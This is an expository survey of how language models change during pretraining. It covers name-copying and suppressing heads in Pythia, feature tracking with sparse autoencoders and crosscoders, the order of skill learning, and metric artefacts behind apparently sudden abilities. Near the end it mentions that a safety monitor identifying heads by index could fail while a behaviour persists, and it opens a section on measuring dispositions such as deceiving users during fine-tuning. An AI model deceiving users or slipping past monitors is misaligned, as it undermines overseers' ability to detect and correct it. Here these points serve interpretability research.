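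The 160-million-weight model's average LD fell as low as −0.75, which means the repeated name was typically about twice as probable as the correct one. Neither name was usually the most probable next word, so this error in their relative probabilities would rarely show up in generated text. It didn't show up in the overall loss either, which fell on a sample of ordinary text from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

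To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that were lowering the LD at the lowest point. They selected 21 of the model's 144 heads using one set of sentences and tested them on others. They replaced each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average output on sentences with no repeated name. This raised the LD by 0.80, and the same test also raised it in the two larger models. In a separate comparison, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09, while none of 200 sets of similar heads had an effect above 0.06.

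The researchers next tested whether these heads copy names. They replaced only the information that the heads read from the first "John" with what the heads would have read from a different name. The heads then gave less support to "John" and more to the substituted name, so they appear to pass on the identity of the name they read.

The head that suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. The researchers found it by replacing each head's output in the finished model with an average and looking for the largest drop in LD. Replacing this head's output lowered the LD from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 78%, so other components must also contribute. At the end of the sentence, this head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and makes that name less likely. It gave the second "John" only 0.9% of its attention at step 2,000, but 85% by step 3,000.

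Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The LD rose from −0.75 to +0.85 and accuracy to 68.7%. This closed 35% of the gap between the lowest point and the final model. The same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap in the two larger models. The lack of suppression therefore accounts for a good part of the dip, but not all of it.

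A separately trained model with more frequent checkpoints gives a better estimate of the delay. The copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and a group of suppressing heads was reliably helpful by step 6,000.

The same information can be harmful early in training and useful later. In the released 160-million-weight model, replacing the internal state at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size raised the LD by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The copying heads in that model also pushed it towards the wrong answer earlier in training but eventually became helpful. Studying only the finished model would not reveal this earlier effect.

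The dip appeared in all nine PolyPythia runs that the researchers checked, with an average minimum of 27.7%. It also appeared with new names, new sentence patterns and names that are two tokens long.

The evidence for the same process in other models is less complete. In two GPT-2 runs, OLMo-1B and several other sizes of Pythia, disrupting information linked to the repeated name helped early in training, and in most of these models it hurt later. The early effect in OLMo-1B was small, at 0.04.

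The researchers also tested models on choosing a plausible end date for a war that began in a given year, such as 1723. Disrupting the information about the starting year slightly improved performance at step 1,000 and worsened it at the end of training, but one of the three models was already above chance by step 1,000. The researchers do not claim that all these cases involve the same circuit, and they have established the roles of the copying and suppressing heads only in the three main Pythia models.

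Here too, the researchers worked backwards. They chose the suppressing head in the finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. They chose the copying heads at the lowest point of the dip, which can be identified only after accuracy has started to recover.

The experiments also don't explain why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model is copying the wrong name, or the training data may favour this order. The experiments changed the model at saved checkpoints, not during training, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to delay copying during training and see whether suppression also develops later.

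## Tracking features and components from one checkpoint to the next

Dahiya and Blondin could trace a suppressing head back through training because a head keeps its place in the network. A feature is harder to trace because it is a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for each token. The direction represents something such as French text or plural nouns, and training can change it while the model continues to represent the same thing. Researchers therefore have to match directions across checkpoints before they can say when a feature formed.

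### One feature, two directions

Suppose a layer represents each token with only two numbers. At checkpoint A, French text produces the activation (3, 0) and code produces (0, 3). A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can detect French by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), which is 3 for French and 0 for code.

By checkpoint B, training has rotated the activations a quarter turn clockwise, so French produces (0, −3) and code produces (3, 0). The old probe now outputs 0 for French and 3 for code. But if the weights that read from this layer have rotated in the same way, the model's predictions are unchanged.

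A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same weakness because its features are also fixed directions. If an SAE trained on the finished model doesn't detect a concept at an early checkpoint, the model may lack the concept at that point or may encode it in another direction.

This makes it hard to interpret the dates in one large survey of concepts. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE with 512 features on the final checkpoint of the Pythia model with 12 billion weights. They applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints, using exam questions as input. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. Some concepts in physics and mathematics were active almost from the start, while those in history, biology and chemistry were inactive until about step 10,000.

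The share of active concepts also fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points in the next 10,000 steps. It seems unlikely that the model forgot so much and relearned it so quickly. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that it may have been reorganising its representations. If so, the curve partly measures how closely the activations resemble those of the final model.

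They took more care when comparing models of different sizes, rotating each smaller model's activations to fit those of the largest as closely as possible. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in models with up to 160 million weights, compared with about 95% in the model with 410 million. Even with the rotation, this comparison shows only which models share the largest model's features, not how many concepts each model has.

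The problem also arises between layers. SAEs trained on middle layers responded mainly to nearby layers, while features from the first layers faded and then partly reappeared in the last layers. A concept that seems to vanish in the middle of the network may still be represented there, but along a different direction.

### Carrying an SAE through training

An SAE reconstructs an activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions:

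$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, or decoder vector, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising activity, so only a few features are active on each token.

Researchers can train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and then match features between checkpoints. A forum post, *sparse features through time*, reports that this worked for the Pythia model with 70 million weights. However, two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations, so a missing match doesn't prove that the model changed.

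Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, instead carried one SAE forward:

1. They trained an SAE on the untrained model's activations, using 300 million tokens.
2. They copied its weights into a new SAE and trained that on the next checkpoint, using only 5 to 15 million tokens.
3. They repeated this through to the end of training and compared what each numbered feature responded to along the way.

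The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much activations can change in a single training step, but most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the researchers skipped some of the later ones.

In Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion weights, features for single tokens came before features for concepts. A feature for the word "century" could be present from the start, whereas one for user authentication, which responded to both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed gradually. Another feature initially responded to every use of "firm", including "hold firm", but by the end of training it responded only to companies.

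An SAE can pick out each token's random embedding, so the earliest token features, like other patterns found in untrained models, are not evidence of learning.

To measure how a feature forms, the team took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint $t$, they compared the average similarity of the activations for these tokens with that of randomly chosen ones:

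$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{Sim}}_{\text{feature}}(t) - \overline{\text{Sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

The measure is the first average minus the second, so averages of 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.5. Both averages use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angles between activations, so rotating all the activations together doesn't change the measure. This makes it better evidence of when a concept forms than a fixed probe is. For most features, the curves rose gradually.

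Most feature directions changed considerably during training, and many kept drifting after the feature's meaning had settled. Xu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but the French example shows that a direction can turn without affecting the predictions if later layers adjust. Some of the drift could also come from repeatedly retraining the SAE. Continuing to train it on one fixed checkpoint would show how much drift this causes.

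The team ran a different control, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint and working backwards. The overall pattern was the same, so early features filling up the dictionary didn't cause it. But they warn that strictly tracking features is impractical, because features can merge and a numbered feature can take on a new meaning. An apparent shift in a feature's meaning may therefore be a change in what that number represents in the SAE rather than a change in the model.

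*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps the directions fixed by training one SAE on activations pooled from a base model and its later reinforcement-learning checkpoints. This works best if directions hardly rotate. In the French example, a pooled SAE might learn two French features and show one disappearing as the other appears.

### Reading birth and death from a crosscoder

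A crosscoder allows a feature to change direction while keeping its identity. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 Pythia checkpoints and trained one crosscoder on all the activations together. For checkpoint $\theta$, with activation $a^\theta(x)$ on token $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

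The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. The first equation combines all checkpoints into a single list of feature activities. The second equation reconstructs each checkpoint from that list, using a separate decoder vector for each feature at each checkpoint.

The sparsity penalty grows with a feature's activity multiplied by the length, or norm, of its decoder vector. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a particular checkpoint, training shrinks its vector there. The norm therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the angle between two vectors shows how far it has turned. Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

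| Feature | Step 512 | Step 5,000 | Step 143,000 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | Norm stays at 1; the direction turns |
| Plural nouns | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | Norm goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1; birth and growth |
| One rare token | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | Norm falls to 0; death |

Feature norms rarely reach exactly zero, because the team's design keeps a small value even for inactive features. To measure lifetimes, the team counted a feature as present if its norm was above 0.3, so the exact time a feature first appears depends partly on this cutoff.

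One study tracked features in a middle layer of each of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed at initialisation, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually.

Most features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature present at 60% of all checkpoints lasted for nearly all of those from step 1,000 onward.

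Before step 1,000, the loss was already falling quickly. Ge and colleagues found that the models were mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, much as the two-layer model did in stage LM1.

Each emergent feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to its direction afterward, and later changes were more gradual. This result supports the finding that directions drift, and it comes from a method that doesn't retrain an SAE at each checkpoint. However, these features had mostly not formed by step 1,000, so their earlier vectors were short and may have pointed in largely arbitrary directions.

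More complex features tended to peak later, though with many exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the correlation between these ratings and peak time was 0.309, so peak time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

To check the norms, the team trained a new probe at each checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867. Since the probes could find a new direction each time, the correlation is good evidence that the norm reflects how easily a simple classifier can read the feature, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

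To test that, they estimated how much each feature contributed to three tasks, including choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that detect the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen largely restored it. The features that mattered most also changed over time, so the model did the task differently at different stages of training.

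*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders trained on two or three checkpoints to calculate each checkpoint's share of a feature's causal effect on a task. For one feature that detects the token "man", the shares were 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Giving such a feature a single date of emergence would be misleading, because it has almost no effect at the middle checkpoint. The paper also finds that detectors for particular tokens develop into features for broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy has levelled off.

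### Heads that change roles

The correspondence problem only partly applies to attention heads. Researchers can always find the same head at the next checkpoint, but it may no longer perform the same function.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components that OLMo-7B uses to complete facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They worked back from each predicted token and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold. They then classified each component by whether it contributed to sentences in general, to names and answers, to answers for one type of relation, or only to particular facts.

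| Attention heads | After 20 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to a relation | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to a fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The share of the model's 1,024 heads that were active rose from 11% to 41%. General heads were fairly stable, while fact-specific heads changed most. Between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model, the overlap in fact-specific heads was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. If each set had 99 heads, they would share 33.

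That overlap makes the turnover look more sudden than it was, because the last intermediate checkpoint was at step 200,000 of about 652,000. A head close to the cutoff can also switch categories after a very small change in its contribution. Hakimi and colleagues report that feed-forward networks (MLPs) remained more stable than attention heads. This fits the account of recall in which MLPs look up the facts, but tracing contributions doesn't test that account.

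A model can change which attention heads it uses for a task without changing its method. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their four tasks was the choice between two names, which Dahiya and Blondin also studied. They scored each connection by estimating how much disrupting it would affect the result, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations on all connections outside it with activations from a different sentence.

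The evidence that a model can keep using the same method after the attention heads carrying it out change comes from the name task. In another case, successor heads, which help the model continue a sequence such as "11, 12", weakened later in training, but performance on a related task with years did not fall. Circuits were more stable in larger models, although their components could still change substantially late in training.

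A safety monitor that identifies a head only by its index could therefore stop working while the behaviour continued. It would be safer to identify the heads again at each checkpoint by testing what they do, as the prefix-matching score does for induction heads.

Features and heads with the same name can also appear at very different times. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads usually emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 950. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in one middle layer mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These features respond to particular repeated patterns, so their late appearance doesn't mean the model learned to copy late.

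### Present, but not necessarily used

A layer can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose its activation is (3, 0.2) and later layers use only the second number. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activation will concentrate on the first number because it is larger, even though only the second affects the prediction.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured this difference in seven models at eight checkpoints each. They split each layer's activations into candidate components and learned a mask $z$, which gives every component a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). The mask minimises

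$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the damage and $\lambda$ sets the cost of keeping components. They then put the masked activations back into the model.

The mask kept 73.0% of the total available mask value when $\mathcal{L}$ measured how well it preserved the activations, but only 6.6% when $\mathcal{L}$ measured how well it preserved the model's predictions. The second mask reconstructed the activations about as badly as replacing them all with their average, but accuracy fell by only 0.80 percentage points. Most of the variation in the activations was therefore unnecessary for these predictions, although each test covered only one token per passage.

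This is strong evidence that a feature's presence is different from the model's use of it, but not that features generally appear before the model uses them. Bernas and colleagues didn't follow individual features or estimate when any of them became useful.

The dictionary can also make features seem to be born or die when they haven't. Barez and colleagues list feature splitting and instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw splitting in their crosscoders, where several features with similar meanings and directions responded to slightly different text. If one of these features dominates early in training and another later, the norms can look as if one concept died and another was born. A dictionary that is too small can also miss features.

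To show that a French feature first appeared at step 5,000, researchers would need to look for it at the surrounding checkpoints with newly trained probes, since its direction may have rotated, and with dictionaries trained from several seeds. To show that the model also began using the feature then, they would need to remove its direction at each checkpoint. This should have little effect before step 5,000, but afterward it should harm predictions of French text more than removing random directions of similar size does.

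Researchers could also add the feature to an earlier checkpoint, after rotating its direction to fit that checkpoint. If this made French words more likely, the later layers were already able to use the feature before the model produced it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the rotated direction might be wrong.

Even these tests wouldn't show that the model's ability in French depended on the feature forming. To test that, researchers would need to fork the training run before step 5,000 and penalise activity along the feature's direction, updating the direction as it changes. Control runs would penalise a random direction by the same amount. If the model learned French equally well in both sets of runs, the feature's formation would not explain the ability.

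## The order in which larger open models learn

Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test questions, which avoids the difficulty of matching features between checkpoints. These tests show roughly when open models learn common words, grammar, facts and combinations of skills.

The table below draws on several of these studies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen) compares models' predictions with simple word statistics. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues) tests 91 small skills. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models to find out how much depends on the random seed. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested whether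 models keep track of what a character in a story believes.

| Behaviour | When | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency and other simple statistics explain over half the variation in predictions | After step 32 to 128, depending on size | Pythia, 14M–12B | Michaelov and colleagues |
| Predictions match word pairs, then sequences of up to five words | After the match with word frequencies peaks | Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba, RWKV | Michaelov and colleagues |
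| Correct word endings become more probable | From about 0.1 billion tokens, levelling off at 1–10 billion | Pythia, 70M–12B | *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* |
| Gender agreement | Begins between steps 100 and 1,000 (0.2–2 billion tokens) | Pythia, 14M–410M | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Better-than-random answers to easy science questions | From about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | Pythia, 14M–410M | van der Wal and colleagues |
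| Copying, then word forms, then translation | Order only | OLMo, LLM360, Pythia, 410M–13B | Liu and colleagues |
| Combined skills | Usually no earlier than their parts | OLMo, LLM360, Pythia, 410M–13B | Liu and colleagues |
| Some tracking of false beliefs | Late in the main stage of pretraining | OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | Rivière and colleagues |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single schedule. Models can also reach the same phase after different numbers of steps and tokens. GPT-2 and the other models that saw about 0.5 million tokens per step generally went through the word-statistics phases in fewer steps than Pythia models, which saw about 2 million. Larger Pythia models tended to go through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but in GPT-2 the smaller models tended to be earlier.

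### Why word frequencies come first

The eleven-word text "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" contains "the" four times, "cat", "saw" and "dog" twice each, and "and" once. Of its ten pairs of neighbouring words, "the cat", "the dog" and "saw the" occur twice each, and the other four occur once each.

A model that has learned only word frequencies gives "the" a probability of 36% everywhere, even right after another "the". A model that has learned word pairs avoids that mistake, but after "dog" it can only split its prediction equally between "and" and "saw". It has to learn longer sequences to predict "and" after "saw the dog" and "saw" after "and the dog".

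Michaelov and colleagues found this progression in every model they examined. They compared each model's probabilities for more than 110,000 words, taken from sentences outside the training data, with probabilities calculated from counts in its training data. The predictions first matched single-word frequencies most closely, then those of word pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models. Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use a transformer's attention, showed the same progression, so it does not depend on attention heads.

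Learning only word frequencies also brings a model's predictions closer to the pair statistics, because common words are common in pairs too. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Chang and Bergen, therefore looks for the point where predictions move away from word frequencies but keep approaching the pair statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, explain the order with a Taylor series, which writes the loss as a sum of successive corrections. For an input $x$ with one coordinate and mean $\mu$, the average loss is

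$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

For text, $x$ is a long list of zeros and ones that marks which token is at each position. Its mean contains the single-token frequencies. The second-order term adds the frequencies of pairs, the third-order term adds those of triples, and so on.

The later terms start out small because their coefficients shrink quickly, from 1/2 to 1/6 to 1/24, and because a sequence can't be more common than the tokens it contains. In the example, "the" begins four of the ten pairs, but "the dog" accounts for only two. Early in training, the model can therefore reduce its loss most easily by matching single-token frequencies. The later terms grow as the model becomes sensitive to longer patterns. Belrose and colleagues offer this as an intuition, since it assumes that the higher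 derivatives of the loss are well behaved in an untrained network.

They also generated artificial text using only the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs, and tested Pythia checkpoints on it. The loss on this text fell early in training and then rose, perhaps because the models had begun to predict structure that the text lacked. Later the loss fell below its earlier low, because the models could use in-context learning to adapt to the text.

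Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had already found a similar bias in image classifiers. But Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead learn frequent patterns first, which in natural data also tend to be simple. The language-model results can't distinguish between these explanations, because a single token is both simpler and more frequent than any sequence that contains it. To do so, researchers would need training data in which some complex pattern is more common than a simple one.

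### A shared order of skills

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that models learn skills in a stable order that reflects how the skills build on one another, which they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. To test it, they looked at skills such as naming a capital city or solving a problem in two steps. Word statistics don't show when a model learns these skills.

They used OLMo 2 models of three sizes, OLMo 3, the LLM360 models Amber and Crystal, and Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. The paper's text lists nine models, but its main results include a tenth, Pythia 2.8B. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the full 300 billion for Pythia. They say the checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

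There were 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or translating "hola" into English. The other 38 tasks combined simple ones, for example by translating "hola" and then reversing the result to get "olleh". In the main analysis, a task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

The team ranked the tasks by when each model learned them, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of models' rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple tasks such as changing a letter's case, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They mostly learned the harder and combined tasks last.

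This agreement depends on the threshold. When the team instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. Liu and colleagues object that under such a threshold, models that can't do a task still count as having learned it. If the fraction is one half, a model whose best accuracy is 10% would count as having learned the task at 5%.

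That objection is reasonable, but the fixed threshold has a different weakness. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place in its ranking, so two models' rankings can agree partly because the models fail at the same tasks, rather than because they learn the others in the same order.

Models sometimes learned a combined task before one or both of its parts, contrary to the hypothesis. They learned the combined task no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. Learning the combined task and its parts at the same checkpoint counted as support for the hypothesis, and widely spaced checkpoints make such ties more likely.

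The team then tried to predict the learning curve of a combined task without testing any checkpoint on it. They extracted a function vector for each task and assumed that tasks with similar vectors have similar curves. The predicted accuracy on task $c$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat a_c(t) = k_c^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y_t$$

where $y_t$ lists the model's accuracies on the other tasks at that step. The list $k_c$ contains the similarities between those tasks and task $c$, $K$ contains their similarities to each other, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ limits overfitting. The result is a weighted combination of the other curves, in which similar tasks have the most influence.

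The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 0.99 for translating French into capitalised English but 0.51 for translating English into capitalised French.

A squared correlation measures whether a prediction has the right shape, so it can stay high even when the level is wrong. When the team predicted the curves for OLMo 2 7B from simple tasks alone, the squared correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.69, but the average error rose from 7 to 21 percentage points. Accurate predictions therefore relied on other combined tasks, some of which were near copies of the held-out task, such as the same exercise in Spanish.

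The method also doesn't forecast what a model will learn later, because it uses the other tasks' accuracies at the same training step and extracts function vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly. It could still save researchers some testing.

### Ten runs of the same model

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs of each size, including the original models. In nearly all 50 runs, accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000. Probes for grammatical and semantic information in the activations improved rapidly until about step 10,000. Accuracy then dropped somewhat in all but the largest of the five sizes, so small models can lose abilities during training.

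Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when all answers match. If two runs choose evenly among four options, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, so agreement on 62.5% gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because all the runs began with the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

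Only two runs clearly deviated, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. To see what had changed inside them, the team summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs moved through the states in order. The two deviating runs skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and they had diverged from the other runs long before their accuracy dropped.

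This is of limited use as an early warning, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. The prediction is also based on only ten runs of this size, so it fits well mostly because these two runs differed so much from the rest.

### Early errors and late skills

Early learning can also leave lasting mistakes. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Meta's OPT on 100 million words and tracked its preferences on all 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, the grammar test that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. The model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in training for 34 types, and only late in training for 9. For the other 24, it preferred the ungrammatical sentences early on and, on average, still did late in training.

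Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading word pairs cause many of these errors. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, while "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" occurs 649 times as often as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that relies on word pairs will tend to prefer the wrong sentence. If the model forms this preference while it is learning word pairs, the weaker evidence from the rest of the sentence may come too late to change it.

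The team judged 14 of the 24 persistent errors to be fair tests of this idea, and 12 of those fitted it. They judged by inspecting the sentences and had not yet compared the model with an actual word-pair model. They also added up perplexities, which grow quickly as sentences become less probable, so a few very odd sentences could decide the result for a whole type. The model's training set was also small, and a model with more data might recover. Researchers could test whether early pairs cause the errors by forking the run before the preference forms and reducing the weight of the misleading pairs.

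*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, by Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, concludes that models learn word forms before meanings. The test for form compares the probabilities of, for example, "books." and "book." after "I love". Fully trained Pythia models assign the correct forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect ones. The test for meaning measures how similar a word's internal representation is to its final version. In Pythia models, this similarity levelled off only after 100 billion tokens.

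Neither test reliably shows when models learn these skills. The probability of correct forms began to rise by about 0.1 billion tokens, or step 48, when Pythia models were still learning which words are common. Part of the rise may come from frequent words and full stops becoming more probable in general. Representations can also keep changing direction after their meaning has stopped changing. Van der Wal and colleagues found that changes in the directions their probes used roughly followed the learning rate. Because the learning rate falls during most of a run, representations might settle late for that reason alone.

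Models seem to learn to track other people's beliefs late in training. Rivière and colleagues tested this with stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or doesn't. The model has to predict where the second character will look for the object. All the Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text, which may explain their failure, although the two families also differ in other ways.

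Even the successful models may have relied partly on a verbal cue. At the end of that stage, they handled false beliefs better than chance when the last sentence said what the character "thinks", but worse than chance when it only described the character looking for the object. The word "thinks" also made them more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had seen the object being moved. Models generally learned to report the object's actual location before they learned to track beliefs, which is consistent with the harder skill building on the easier one.

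In the 13-billion-weight model, accuracy on some of the true-belief stories dropped suddenly late in pretraining. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one, so a small change in these probabilities could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Because all 192 stories came from 12 templates, many similar answers could have changed together.

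### What "sudden" can mean

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. Their argument applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

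Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

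The probability per token rises steadily, but accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up.

This also matters for the implicit curriculum, because Liu and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct. To reach 80% accuracy, a model needs a probability of 0.8 on a one-token answer, but about 0.96 on each token of a five-token answer. Tokenizers probably split "olleh" into more pieces than "hello", so some combined tasks may seem to be learned later partly because their answers are longer.

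The time axis can also mislead readers about how abrupt a change is. Steps 1,000 to 10,000 of Pythia's training take up about a fifth of a plot with a logarithmic axis but only 6% of one with a linear axis, so the same change looks gradual on the logarithmic plot and abrupt on the linear one.

Scoring with continuous metrics smooths out some jumps but not all, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). For example, runs with different seeds can fall into two separate groups instead of spreading out evenly. In Chen and colleagues' results, BERT's grammatical abilities also rose sharply under continuous measures.

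A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model has to learn 100 equally common kinds of token, one after another, and the loss on each kind drops from 3 to 1 within 100 steps. The average loss then falls by a steady 0.02 every 100 steps, even though the loss on each kind drops abruptly.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, presents a method called POLCA for finding such changes. POLCA splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from different directions in which the weights move. This can reveal changes that don't show up even in the loss on a single token. For example, if movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 and movement in another raises it by 0.5, the token's loss stays the same.

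The team then grouped tokens whose losses changed similarly along a single direction. Many of the groups matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and in some groups the loss dropped suddenly at different points in training. Along one direction, when the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, and vice versa.

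The ordinary loss curves for these groups were smooth, and grouping tokens by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. A hidden breakthrough is therefore a sudden change in one part of the loss, and the model's behaviour need not change suddenly with it. With so many directions and groups, some curves would look abrupt by chance, so it is better evidence that the groups make grammatical sense than that any single curve has an abrupt shape.

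## When misaligned behaviour appears during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a con artist or a film villain, so its own dispositions are hard to identify. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make one speaker, the assistant, much more likely than the others. Developers release that assistant, and researchers can ask it the same questions at every checkpoint. For these reasons, researchers usually measure safety-relevant dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users, after pretraining.

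Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the tokens in the assistant's answers. The runs are far shorter than pretraining, and one experiment below used only 43 steps. Researchers often freeze the original weights and train only a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it.

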